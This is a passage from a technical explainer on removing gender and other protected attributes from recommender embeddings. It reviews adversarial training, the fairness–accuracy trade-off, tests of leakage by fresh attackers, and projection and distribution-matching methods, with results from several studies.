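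It's unclear how much information about age remains, because the paper doesn't give the error for a constant guess, the baseline equivalent to 0.5 for gender. The attacker also predicts a single number, as the adversary does, so it can miss differences between groups of users with the same average age.

### The same method in other hands

Losses of 2% to 5% look modest, but the method's own designers measured them. In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested the method against their own system, LEGO, and extended it to two other recommenders. These are their results for gender on MovieLens-1M.

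| Recommender | Method | Balanced accuracy | NDCG | Change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultVAE | Adversarial | 0.721 → 0.637 | 0.044 → 0.024 | −46% |
| LightGCN (graph-based) | Adversarial | 0.713 → 0.642 | 0.046 → 0.022 | −52% |
| NCF (neural network) | Adversarial | 0.761 → 0.552 | 0.041 → 0.043 | +4% |
| MultVAE | LEGO | 0.721 → 0.532 | 0.044 → 0.044 | 0% |

NDCG is far lower throughout than in the earlier experiments, which suggests the test was harder, so only the relative changes are comparable. The same method, on the same recommender and the same film ratings, lowered NDCG by 2.5% in one laboratory and 46% in another, and the second laboratory also removed less of the protected information. Tuning may explain some of this gap, because adversarial training is sensitive to it and researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than its rivals. The small gain on NCF is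 within the variation between runs.

Other recent results vary just as much. The federated system that Li, Fang and colleagues tested in 2025 lost about 10% of its NDCG in one recommender. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports no trade-off on MovieLens-1M. When prompts did not state the user's gender, its method had the lowest unfairness between men and women and the highest accuracy, ahead even of systems designed only for accuracy. In *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026), one training run supplies five levels of fairness, so an operator can choose the trade-off.

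Quoting any one of these percentages as the loss from removal would be a mistake, because they vary with the recommender and the tuning at least as much as with the amount of information removed.

### Why a good recommender must lose something

Even so, no tuning can avoid making some recommendations worse. If more women than men like a certain drama, a recommendation for it is a clue to the user's gender. To remove that clue, a system has to recommend the drama to equal shares of women and men, which means withholding it from some women who would like it or recommending it to some men who wouldn't.

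Take 100 women, 75 of whom like the drama, and 100 men, 25 of whom do. Suppose the system knows exactly who they are. Left alone, it makes no mistakes, and an attacker who answers "woman" for everyone who gets the drama has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Under statistical parity (also called demographic parity), the system must choose one share for both groups:

| Share of each group that gets the drama | Fewest possible errors, women | Fewest possible errors, men | Total |
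|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 75% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 25 | 75 | 100 |

In the second row, for example, the system gives the drama to 50 of the 75 women who like it, to all 25 men who like it and to 25 men who don't. As long as the same share of women and men get the drama, the total number of errors can't fall below 50.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result. Let a and b be the shares of the two groups that actually like the item. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity,

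error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |a − b|

The proof takes three steps:

1. If a share a of a group likes the item and a share r gets it, the group's error rate is at least |a − r|. If 75% like it and 50% get it, at least 25% must be errors.
2. Parity means that r is the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least |a − r| + |r − b|.
3. Going from a to b by way of r can't be shorter than going directly, so that sum is at least |a − b|.

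The proof does not depend on how the system achieves parity, so the bound applies to methods with and without an adversary. It also applies to any prediction made from an embedding that carries no information about gender, because such predictions always satisfy parity.

The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so it can hide which group gets most of the errors. In a population like that of MovieLens-1M, with 72 men and 28 women in every 100 users, giving the drama to 25% of each group causes 14 errors, all among women, while giving it to 75% causes 36, all among men. A system that minimises average error under parity will choose 25%, so half of the women get a wrong recommendation and none of the men do. Ganhör and colleagues repeated women in the training data, which works against this by giving the groups equal weight. However, they report only average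 NDCG and leave to later work which users get worse recommendations.

Several conditions limit what the theorem says about real recommenders.

- **It concerns a yes-or-no reaction to one item.** NDCG measures a ranked list. If a catalogue holds plenty of items that men and women like equally, a system may be able to fill ten places with them at little cost.
- **It requires exact parity.** Zhao and Gordon also show that the floor drops by whatever difference remains. If the drama goes to 60% of women and 40% of men, the error rates need only add up to 0.3.
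- **It limits total error, not the increase in error.** A recommender that is wrong about 30% of women and 30% of men already has a total of 0.6, which is above the floor of 0.5. It might reach parity without making any more mistakes.
- **It counts any departure from recorded behaviour as an error.** In job recommendation, where past behaviour may reflect discrimination, some of those departures may be exactly what the designers want.

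Leakage that remains after removal lowers the floor in the same way. The total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. It equals twice the best possible attacker's balanced accuracy, minus one. The attacker's balanced accuracy against Adv-MultVAE on films was 0.572. If no attacker could do better, the distance would be 0.144, and the floor for the drama would be 0.356 instead of 0.5. If a stronger attacker exists, the floor is even lower.

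The theorem is compatible with experiments that find no loss of accuracy, because current recommenders make many mistakes for reasons unrelated to gender, and most "cleaned" embeddings still contain information about gender. The unavoidable part of the loss should matter more as recommenders improve and removal becomes more complete.

Zhao and Gordon tested their argument on 1994 census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Because 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, a model that predicts high earnings equally often for both groups must have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 0.197. Without an adversary, their network's two error rates added up to 0.275, and it predicted high earnings for men more often than for women by 18.9 percentage points. A moderately weighted adversary cut that difference to 3.2 points and raised the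 total error to 0.295. Ten times the weight cut the difference only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the total error to 0.360.

A different fairness requirement can avoid the otherwise unavoidable loss of accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor can satisfy a requirement of equal error rates, even when the two groups behave differently. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) makes a related exception in adversarial training for recommenders. Its adversary also receives the user's true reaction to the item, and the aim is to remove only the information about gender that this reaction doesn't explain. In the example, the system could then send the drama to everyone who likes it, provided that the women and men among them have similar embeddings. Gender could still be predicted from the recommendation with a balanced accuracy of 0.75,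 so this approach may help with fairness but gives up much of the privacy.

### Do the groups get more equal recommendations?

Removing gender from a recommender does not necessarily make its recommendations equally good for men and women. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding group membership helps to equalise error rates only if the same prediction rule suits both groups and the data contain little noise. In their census experiment, the difference between the error rates of men and women fell only slightly, from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.106 with the moderate one.

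In the broadest check on recommenders, a reproducibility study called *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected 15 published methods for treating groups of users more fairly. They looked for the code in the papers and online, and wrote to the researchers when they couldn't find it. Eight of the 15 methods were reproducible, meaning their code ran on new data with minor changes. Some of the code they received was missing important parts.

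They then tested the eight on MovieLens-1M and on a Last.fm dataset with 268 users. One measure was the gap between the groups in recommendation quality. The other, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, shows how differently the system distributes its predicted scores in the two groups, with 0 meaning no difference. Here are four of the results for gender on MovieLens-1M:

| Method | Quality | Gap in quality | Difference in scores |
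|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the training data (ItemKNN) | NDCG 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.030 → 0.031 |
| Re-ranking the lists (BiasedMF) | NDCG 0.112 → 0.112 | 0.016 → 0.013 | 0.033 → 0.006 |
| Penalising dependence on gender (PMF) | Rating error 0.863 → 0.870 | 0.029 → 0.046 | 0.056 → 0.032 |
| FairGo, with an adversary | Rating error 0.895 → 0.892 | 0.038 → 0.034 | 0.048 → 0.045 |

The methods hardly changed quality in most cases, but they often hardly changed unfairness either. The two measures of unfairness can also move in opposite directions. In the third row, the penalty made the predicted ratings more alike for men and women but widened the gap in how accurate they were.

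FairGo is the only one of the eight that uses an adversary. Its designers reported that it removed nearly all the gender information a linear attacker could find in its vectors. Boratto and colleagues measured predicted ratings instead, and found that they were almost as unequal between genders as before. For age, the rating error and both measures of unfairness rose slightly. Boratto and colleagues didn't repeat the attack on the vectors, so their version may have removed less than the original. On the Last.fm data, FairGo cut the gender gap from 0.151 to 0.038, but rating error also fell, from 1.609 to 1.283. The untreated model was the least accurate in the comparison, and much of the improvement may come from repairing it.

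Which group gets worse recommendations also varies by dataset. Women are the minority in both datasets, but they got worse recommendations than men on MovieLens-1M and better ones from most systems on Last.fm. An adversary that makes the groups indistinguishable does so regardless of which one is worse off.

Methods that target the gap directly also have mixed results. In *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) added artificial interactions to the histories of the worse-served group. In one recommender, this eliminated the gender gap on the data they used to choose the interactions, but a gap of 0.014 in NDCG remained on the test data. The basic version of the procedure widened the gap in two other recommenders.

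A system can also lose accuracy and become less fair. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) balanced men and women in the data used to train a language model to make recommendations. The right item then appeared in the top ten in 11.32% of cases, down from 12.47%, and the gap between men and women grew from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. The study changed the training data rather than removing an attribute from a vector, but its result is a reason not to treat lost accuracy as evidence of greater fairness.

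### How users judge the result

NDCG measures how well a system predicts what people already chose, so it can't show whether they would welcome less stereotyped suggestions. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked more than 200 college students to judge recommended college majors (*When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, 2023). On average, the students preferred the recommender that used gender to a debiased one, although the debiased one was just as accurate in tests on existing data.

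Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, identified flaws in that comparison. The debiased model appeared to have learned from 67% more data and lacked a term for how popular each major was. The students might have been reacting to the missing popularity term rather than the removal of gender bias.

Krause and colleagues repeated the study with adult education courses and two closely matched models. Their debiased model gives each course one constant for women and another for men, which absorb the average effect of gender on the course's appeal. The model learns these constants in training and sets them to zero when it recommends. This reduced the average difference between a course's rank for women and for men from 3.80 places to 1.43, with no measurable loss of NDCG.

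The researchers recruited German speakers online and kept 762 valid responses, 378 from women and 384 from men. Each participant made ten choices, each time picking a favourite from four courses, then rated five recommended courses they had not yet seen. Half got the standard recommender and half the debiased one. Independently of this, half read a short explanation of gender bias, which included the claim that an algorithm had removed stereotypes from their recommendations, whether or not this was true.

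Women rated the standard recommendations higher, both for quality and how much they liked the courses. Men showed no significant preference but leaned slightly towards the debiased ones. The explanation made no significant difference. These effects are small, and the difference between how women and men responded to debiasing accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings.

Neither study used an adversary or measured leakage, so the results concern lists with weaker gender patterns and may not hold for lists from a cleaned embedding. The participants also gave opinions about courses they didn't have to take or pay for.

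Women's apparent preference for stereotyped suggestions may come from the gender balance of the training data. Women made up 74% of the people whose choices trained the models, so the standard recommender may have learned their tastes better, and removing gender patterns may have hurt its suggestions for women more than for men. Krause and colleagues propose training one model mostly on women's choices and another mostly on men's. If the preference followed the majority, it would have more to do with group size than with gender.

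## How much of the attribute survives?

In adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy measures only how well that one classifier predicts the protected attribute from the embeddings. Even when that accuracy falls to 50% on two equally large groups, which is no better than chance, another classifier may still predict the attribute from the same embeddings.

### Why an adversary can fail while the attribute remains

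The adversary may be too simple to detect an attribute that remains in the embeddings. Suppose two women have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear adversary minimizes its cross-entropy loss by setting its weights to zero and giving everyone a confidence of 0.5. The gradient it passes to the embedding is (confidence − label) × weights, which is now zero, so training stops removing gender. But gender can still be recovered by multiplying each user's two numbers, which gives +1 for both women and −1 for both men.

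A more flexible adversary can fail too, because the embeddings keep changing while it learns. Each update to the recommender moves the embeddings to defeat the adversary's current weights, so the adversary is always applying a slightly outdated rule. A new classifier works with frozen embeddings and can train until it stops improving. In the earlier example of the woman and man who swapped sides, a new classifier correctly classified both people after the adversary had misclassified them.

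Even so, the attacker's accuracy is only a lower bound on leakage. An attacker may stay at chance because it had too few examples or is the wrong kind of classifier. A fresh linear attacker trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing from the four users above.

### The gap between adversary and attacker

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured how misleading the adversary's score can be. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, to turn tweets into vectors. A classifier used each vector to predict either whether the tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. Meanwhile, an adversary with gradient reversal tried to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age group.

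The race labels came from an automatic method that used the author's location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 Twitter users. The researchers balanced the data so that chance accuracy was always 50%.

After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. The attacker's task was hard because it learned from the vectors that adversarial training had tried to remove race from. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

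| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points | 74.7% → 72.5% |

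Training removed only 16% of the attacker's advantage over chance for gender and 22% for age, even though the adversary could barely detect either. For race in the sentiment task, it removed 59%.

Even when average accuracy is close to chance, the attribute can also be easy to predict for some individuals. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times, with a new attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers made the same prediction for 946 of the 10,000 test tweets, and that prediction was right for 776 of these, or 82%. The tweets that attackers consistently got right tended to contain rarer words, which may have appeared too few times in training for the adversary to remove the information they carry about race. Obscure films or songs might have the same effect in a recommender, though that is a guess.

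The researchers also tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it a larger hidden layer, raising λ, or training several adversaries at once. This table shows the attacker's accuracy in the best result for each approach.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger hidden layer | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
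| Higher λ | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting fully removed the protected attribute, and more adversary capacity didn't reliably help. With the two largest adversaries, the attacker predicted age with 60.2% and 59.8% accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn its main task.

The problem is harder for recommenders because taste and gender are correlated. When Elazar and Goldberg built a similar correlation between race and sentiment into their data, an attacker could still predict race with 60.6% accuracy after training with the standard adversary. Every larger adversary did worse, leaving the attacker's accuracy at 63.8% to 69.4%. Using five adversaries together lowered it to 58.6%.

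### Does later work confirm the warning?

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up written with Elazar, narrowed the claim. It repeated the gender and age experiments with a new test set that contained no tweets by authors in the training data. Attackers against the adversarially trained model then scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly above chance.

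Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers, without retraining, to text from other sources, including blogs and hotel reviews. Most results were close to 50%. The main exception was age on blogs, at 55.1%. They conclude that the attackers had learned quirks of one sample of authors, and that such leakage wouldn't bias decisions about new people.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The test shows that the attackers' rules don't transfer, but a new attacker trained on the blogs might have found a different rule. Attackers against the unprotected model transferred about as badly, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training in particular. The team also didn't retest race, for which the original attack had worked on unseen tweets. Still, their stricter test is a good reason to distrust small amounts of leakage measured on a single sample.

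Fresh attackers also found leakage in recommenders after adversarial training, as they did with Adv-MultVAE. The most careful recent tests come from other fields. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used five kinds of fresh attacker on census, credit and crime data and on chest X-rays. They included adversarial training only in the X-ray experiments, and their main results come from a different removal method. Every method reduced leakage, but none eliminated it. On the non-medical data, the best results left attackers with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58.

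They also found that leakage can disappear across a whole population but remain among people who share an outcome. In the previous section's example, when half of each group gets the drama, whether a user gets it no longer helps predict gender across all users. But a user who likes the drama and doesn't get it must be a woman, because every man who likes it gets it.

In Dutch census data, where the outcome was whether someone had a high-level job, removal lowered the AUC for predicting gender from 0.77 to 0.52 overall. Among people with the same outcome, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.79, an increase that testing with an attacker given only the vector would not reveal.

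### Outputs can look neutral when vectors are not

Some studies test a cleaned model's behavior instead of running a new attacker on its vectors. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, combined gradient reversal with text scrubbing, which removes names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. They used 24,000 gender-balanced synthetic CVs and nine text embedding models.

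Before adversarial training, a classifier given the original biographies and other CV data predicted gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. After scrubbing, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%. Word choice or other features of the text evidently still revealed gender.

The researchers then trained a network to score applicants, with and without gradient reversal, and counted how many of the top 100 belonged to the less represented gender. With vectors from a model called RoBERTa, the count was 23 for the original biographies. Gradient reversal alone raised it to 40, scrubbing alone to 42, and both together to 39. With vectors from another model, MPNet, adding gradient reversal to scrubbed text raised the count from 41 to 44.

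These results suggest that scrubbing did at least as much as reversal to balance the ranking, and that reversal added little consistent benefit afterwards. They don't show how much gender information reversal removed, because the researchers did not train an attacker on the resulting network.

*Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, October 2026) shows that an output test can be badly misleading. The researchers applied gradient reversal to three language models that accept speech, training each model's audio encoder against an adversary that predicts gender. They then played each model 970 recordings, balanced by gender, and asked whether the speaker was male or female, with "unclear" as a third option.

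| Model | Correct before | Correct after | No answer after | Correct when it answered | Answered "female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% | 46.0% | 28.8% | 64.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% | 54.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 95.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 39.0% |

All three models seem to end up near chance, but Qwen3-Omni did so by answering "female" almost every time. The percentages imply that nearly all of its rare "male" answers were correct, which suggests that the encoder still carried some information about gender and that the model had become much less likely to answer "male".

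Nemotron's score is low for a different reason. It sometimes gave no answer, which counts as wrong. When it did answer, it was right four times out of five. When asked to describe a voice, it also used the correct pronoun 72% of the time.

The selection procedure may have encouraged such shortcuts. For each model, Al Ali and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings and kept only versions that scored below 60% on the gender question, regardless of how they reached that score. They acknowledge that accuracy alone can mislead and that some perception of gender remained. They didn't train a new attacker on the encoder, so these figures don't show how much remained.

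Adversarial training weakened the influence of a speaker's gender on the models' stereotyped word choices but did not remove it. The researchers asked the models which of two words, such as "collaborative" or "independent", better described the speaker. They summarised the link between voice and stereotype as an odds ratio, which is 1 if the speaker's gender makes no difference. The ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.11 in Qwen2-Audio, from 1.27 to 1.11 in Qwen3-Omni and from 1.28 to 1.20 in Nemotron.

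### Reading gender from the recommended list

A recommended list can also leak an attribute, even if nobody outside the company sees the embedding. Zhang and Liu measured this with top-20 lists from LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, and FairMI, a recommender designed to keep private attributes out of its embeddings. They gave their classifiers different amounts of information. The table shows how accurately the classifiers predicted gender on MovieLens-1M when 90% of the other users had disclosed theirs.

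| Information used | LightGCN | FairMI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess "man" | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| The list alone | 0.710 | 0.573 |
| The list and the recommender's item vectors | 0.738 | 0.638 |
| The list and film titles, read by a language model | 0.739 | 0.721 |
| The list, the titles and other users' histories | 0.764 | 0.739 |

The headline figure of 0.764 is only 4.7 percentage points above the constant guess, and it depends on much more than the list, which doesn't beat the constant guess on its own.

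These are plain accuracies, so they don't prove that the list is free of gender information. Zhang and Liu also report an F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. For LightGCN's list alone, the F1 score was 0.64. If they averaged it over men and women, always guessing the same gender would score about 0.42, which would mean the list does contain gender information.

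In the FairMI column, the apparent removal of the attribute depends heavily on which classifier is used as the attacker. FairMI cuts accuracy by 14 points when the classifier is given only the list, but by only 2.5 points for the best-informed classifier. The list-only accuracy of 0.573 is also far below what a constant guess achieves, so it may reflect a poor classifier more than a list that hides the attribute.

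Changing the lists directly had little effect. When Zhang and Liu replaced some of LightGCN's recommendations with other items from the same category, accuracy in one of their tests fell from 0.752 to 0.749. They didn't test an adversarially trained recommender, so these results don't establish how much gender information remains in lists made from embeddings cleaned that way.

### What a sound leakage test needs

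A sound test starts with several kinds of newly trained attacker. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, a tree-based method and three neural networks, and reported the highest of the five scores. On cleaned vectors from a dataset of criminal defendants, logistic regression predicted race with an AUC of 0.52, while the tree-based method reached 0.56. Nonlinear attackers are necessary even after linear erasure, which guarantees protection only against linear attackers. Reporting the highest score favours lucky results, so the team also calculated wider confidence intervals.

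The attackers should be tested on people whose data was not used to train the attackers or the recommender. All of a person's records should be in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise an attacker may recognise individuals instead of learning about the group. The test users should also resemble the people the system will serve. When Parikh and colleagues changed how common the outcome was in each group, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19, although the model was the same.

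Scoring has to give both groups equal weight, as balanced accuracy does. Balanced accuracy would still be only 0.545 for Qwen3-Omni, so a test should also report AUC, which doesn't depend on how readily a classifier gives one answer. The test should count refusals separately. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) note that accuracy can mislead when an attacker memorises its examples. They instead measured how much a model's vectors help to compress a list of the protected labels, which indicates how easy the attribute is to extract.

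Finally, researchers need to repeat the whole process, including the adversarial training, from different random starting points. On one small dataset, Parikh and colleagues got AUCs of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.57 from three runs of the same method.

Repetition doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few test users. A test set of one fifth of MovieLens-1M has about 1,200 people, about 340 of them women. Near chance, the 95% margin of error for balanced accuracy is about ±0.03. An attacker that has learned nothing could therefore score 0.53, and one whose true balanced accuracy is 0.53 could score 0.50.

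## Do methods without an adversary remove it better?

Adversarial training teaches the recommender to hide the attribute from one classifier, but a different classifier may still find it. Other methods don't train against a classifier. Some calculate which direction in the embedding space reveals gender and remove it. Others give men's and women's embeddings the same distribution, which would prevent any classifier from inferring gender from them. These methods are usually faster and more stable, but the evidence that they hide more of the attribute is weaker than their published results suggest.

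### Deleting a direction

A linear probe is a classifier that scores a vector z by taking its dot product with a list of weights, w. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, build on a method called iterative null-space projection, which works like this:

1. Freeze the trained model and collect its vectors.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from them.
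3. Subtract from every vector the part that points along the probe's weights, which gives z − (w · z / w · w) w.
4. Train a new probe on the results, and repeat until probes no longer predict the attribute.

If w = (3, 4) and z = (2, 1), the probe's score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Since w · w is 25, step 3 subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) = 0. Every other user's score also becomes zero, so this probe can no longer be used to distinguish users. The vectors with a score of zero make up the probe's null space, which gives the method its name.

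A new probe may still succeed after the projection. Suppose the women's vectors average (1, 0) and the men's (−1, 0), but the best linear probe is (3, 4) because the two coordinates are correlated. The projection moves the averages to (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.64, 0.48), which still differ. A second round would remove the difference, but each round deletes one dimension and these vectors have only two, so every user's vector would become (0, 0). Real embeddings have enough dimensions for more rounds, but each round may delete information about taste.

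LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a linear method from 2023, avoids the repetition. It makes the group averages equal in a single step, and among all linear edits that do this, it chooses the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two groups, let d be the difference between their averages. LEACE still uses the best linear probe to decide how far to move each vector, but moves it along d:

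z − (w · z / w · d) d

Here d is (2, 0), so (2, 1) becomes (−1.33, 1). The probe's score is again zero, but now both groups average (0, 0), and the second number is unchanged.

If every group has the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for cross-entropy and every other convex loss (one whose curve never bends downwards). With such a loss, replacing each user's score with their group's average score can't raise the average loss. Groups with the same average vector also have the same average score under a linear probe, so the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the probe. The guarantee is exact for the users on whom engineers fitted the edit, but only approximate for new ones.

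The guarantee has little bearing on other classifiers. In the earlier example of four users at (±1, ±1), the product of a user's two numbers is positive for women and negative for men. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a quadratic probe that uses the product still classifies every user correctly. Ties aside, a linear probe without a constant term gives opposite points opposite answers, so it is right about one woman and one man, which is no better than chance.

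Even a straight line can do better than chance if it doesn't pass through the middle. The rule "woman if the two numbers add up to more than 1" classifies three of the four users correctly. This doesn't contradict the proof, which limits a probe's average loss but not its accuracy at every cut-off.

### Kernelised projection in a language model

Adding more numbers to each vector before training the probe can catch such patterns. If the four users' vectors had a third number, the product of the first two, a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would predict gender perfectly, and projection could remove it. Choosing the right products by hand is impractical for a long vector. Cui and colleagues instead add 4,096 cosines of random combinations of the vector's numbers. Linear probes on these extra features can approximate a large family of curved classifiers, known as kernel classifiers.

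They apply this to a recommender built on Llama 3.2, a language model with about a billion parameters. The prompt contains the user's ID number and the ID numbers of films the user has watched, and the model summarises the prompt in a single vector. The method adds a little random noise to this vector, lengthens it with the cosines, and computes the projection from a series of probes.

The next step undoes much of this. The rest of the model takes a vector of the original length, so Cui and colleagues keep only the block of the projection matrix that acts on the original numbers. The resulting edit is linear, even though curved features helped to choose it. The block generally doesn't remove the directions that the probes found, although Cui and colleagues argue that it does. If a probe has weights a on the original numbers and b on the added ones, the block removes only a share ‖a‖² / (‖a‖²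 + ‖b‖²) of the vector's component along a. For the four users, a is (0, 0), so the block leaves every vector unchanged and the quadratic probe still succeeds.

To remove several attributes, the system adds an adapter after each of the model's attention blocks. A first gate gives the attributes weights that add up to 1 and applies each attribute's projection in proportion to its weight. If three attributes have equal weights, the earlier vector (2, 1) moves only a third of the way towards (0.8, −0.6), and the probe's score falls from 10 to 6.7. Shrinking everyone's score by a third doesn't make men and women harder to tell apart, although the reductions may add up over many blocks.

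A second gate then adds small trainable corrections to restore accuracy. These learn only from the recommendation loss, which doesn't penalize restoring gender information, so they could bring it back too. To guard against this, the system tests for leakage after each pass through the training data and recalculates the projections if leakage exceeds a set limit. Cui and colleagues report needing at most three recalculations.

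They measured leakage by training a two-layer neural network on the frozen vectors and recording how far its AUC was from 0.5. To measure accuracy, they had each system rank the film a user watched next among 99 others. These are the results on MovieLens-1M when the prompt includes the viewing history. UP5 is an earlier adversarial system for language-model recommenders.

| System | Right film ranked first | Right film in top ten | Distance of AUC from 0.5 |
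|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 58.0% | 82.7% | 0.219 for gender, 0.178 averaged over three attributes |
| Gender removed | 39.7% | 64.9% | 0.009 |
| Gender, age and occupation removed | 56.1% | 81.7% | 0.002 on average |
| UP5, gender removed | 26.8% | 64.4% | 0.042 |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the gain over UP5. But compared with the same language model without removal, deleting gender alone lowered the figure in the first column by 18 percentage points, while deleting all three attributes lowered it by only two. This is probably because the version for several attributes includes the corrections, while the single-attribute version uses only projection.

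The leakage of 0.002 is suspiciously low. An attacker that gave all 6,040 users random scores would typically have an AUC for gender that differs from 0.5 by about 0.007, and by more for small occupational groups. A result this close to 0.5 suggests that the attacker gave nearly everyone the same score, which can happen when the attribute is gone but also when the attacker has failed to train.

The model outputs an item identifier, such as a film's number, so the experiment measured a vector and a ranking. It doesn't show how the projection would affect prose. The projection could in principle run in a language model, like steering, which shifts the model's hidden states along a chosen direction.

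### Making the groups look alike

A stronger aim is to give men's and women's embeddings the same distribution, so that any region of the embedding space contains the same share of each group. No attacker of any type could then exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Engineers need a way to measure the distance between the two distributions, which the recommender can then reduce during training like any other loss.

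The Wasserstein distance measures how far users would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. It takes a lot of computation for long vectors. The sliced Wasserstein distance is a substitute that takes less, because it compares the groups along one direction at a time. For each of many random directions, it places every user on a line, sorts the men and the women separately, and pairs the lowest man with the lowest woman, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. It then averages the squared gaps over all pairs and directions.

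For the four users at (±1, ±1), both the women and the men are at −1 and 1 along the horizontal direction, so the gap is zero. Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the women are at −1.41 and 1.41 while both men are at 0, so the average squared gap is 2. Sliced Wasserstein regularisation averages the squared gap over directions and adds the result, multiplied by a weight λ, to the recommendation loss. Training then moves these users even though their group averages are already equal. The method needs attribute labels but no adversary.

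*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) pulls every group towards a common centre. The recommender first trains normally until its embeddings reflect users' tastes. The system then calculates a centre distribution at regular intervals and adds each group's squared Wasserstein distance from that centre to the loss. The centre stays fixed between calculations, so the recommender has a steadier target than it would with an adversary.

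The centre must remain spread out, because giving every user the same embedding would also erase their tastes. It also lies closer to larger groups, so that fewer users have to move far. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with 72 men at 1 and 28 women at −1. The centre is then 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × (−1) = 0.44, so men move by 0.56 and women by 1.44. Placing the centre closer to the majority protects average accuracy, but it changes the minority's embeddings most, and the average may not show whether their recommendations get worse.

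Feng and colleagues tested RAID, which doesn't use an adversary, with three recommenders on MovieLens-1M. In all three, it reduced the balanced accuracy of an attacker predicting gender from 0.70–0.75 to 0.50, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.52–0.61. RAID lowered NDCG by 12% to 13% in these tests, and adversarial training lowered it by 6% to 14%. Across all their datasets and attributes, the average NDCG loss was 6% for RAID and 15% for adversarial training.

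Neither method worked in every case. On Last.fm-360K, a music dataset with 130,046 users, RAID reduced balanced accuracy for gender in a graph-based recommender only from 0.731 to 0.644. Adversarial training made gender easier to predict in a neural recommender on the same data, raising balanced accuracy from 0.716 to 0.982.

Feng and colleagues also tested RAID on MovieLens-1M against other types of attacker. Gender scores ranged from 0.41 for a support vector machine to 0.53 for a method based on decision trees. Scores below 0.5 don't mean extra protection, because reversing the answers of an attacker that scores 0.41 would make them right 59% of the time.

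One possible cause is that the method matches the groups on the same users that researchers later use to train and test the attacker. Suppose both groups' embeddings average exactly zero after matching. If the women in the attacker's training sample average slightly above zero, the women held back for testing must average below it. An attacker that learns "high means woman" will then tend to misclassify them. The match may therefore be partly specific to these users, and new users' embeddings could still reveal gender.

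### Removal after training

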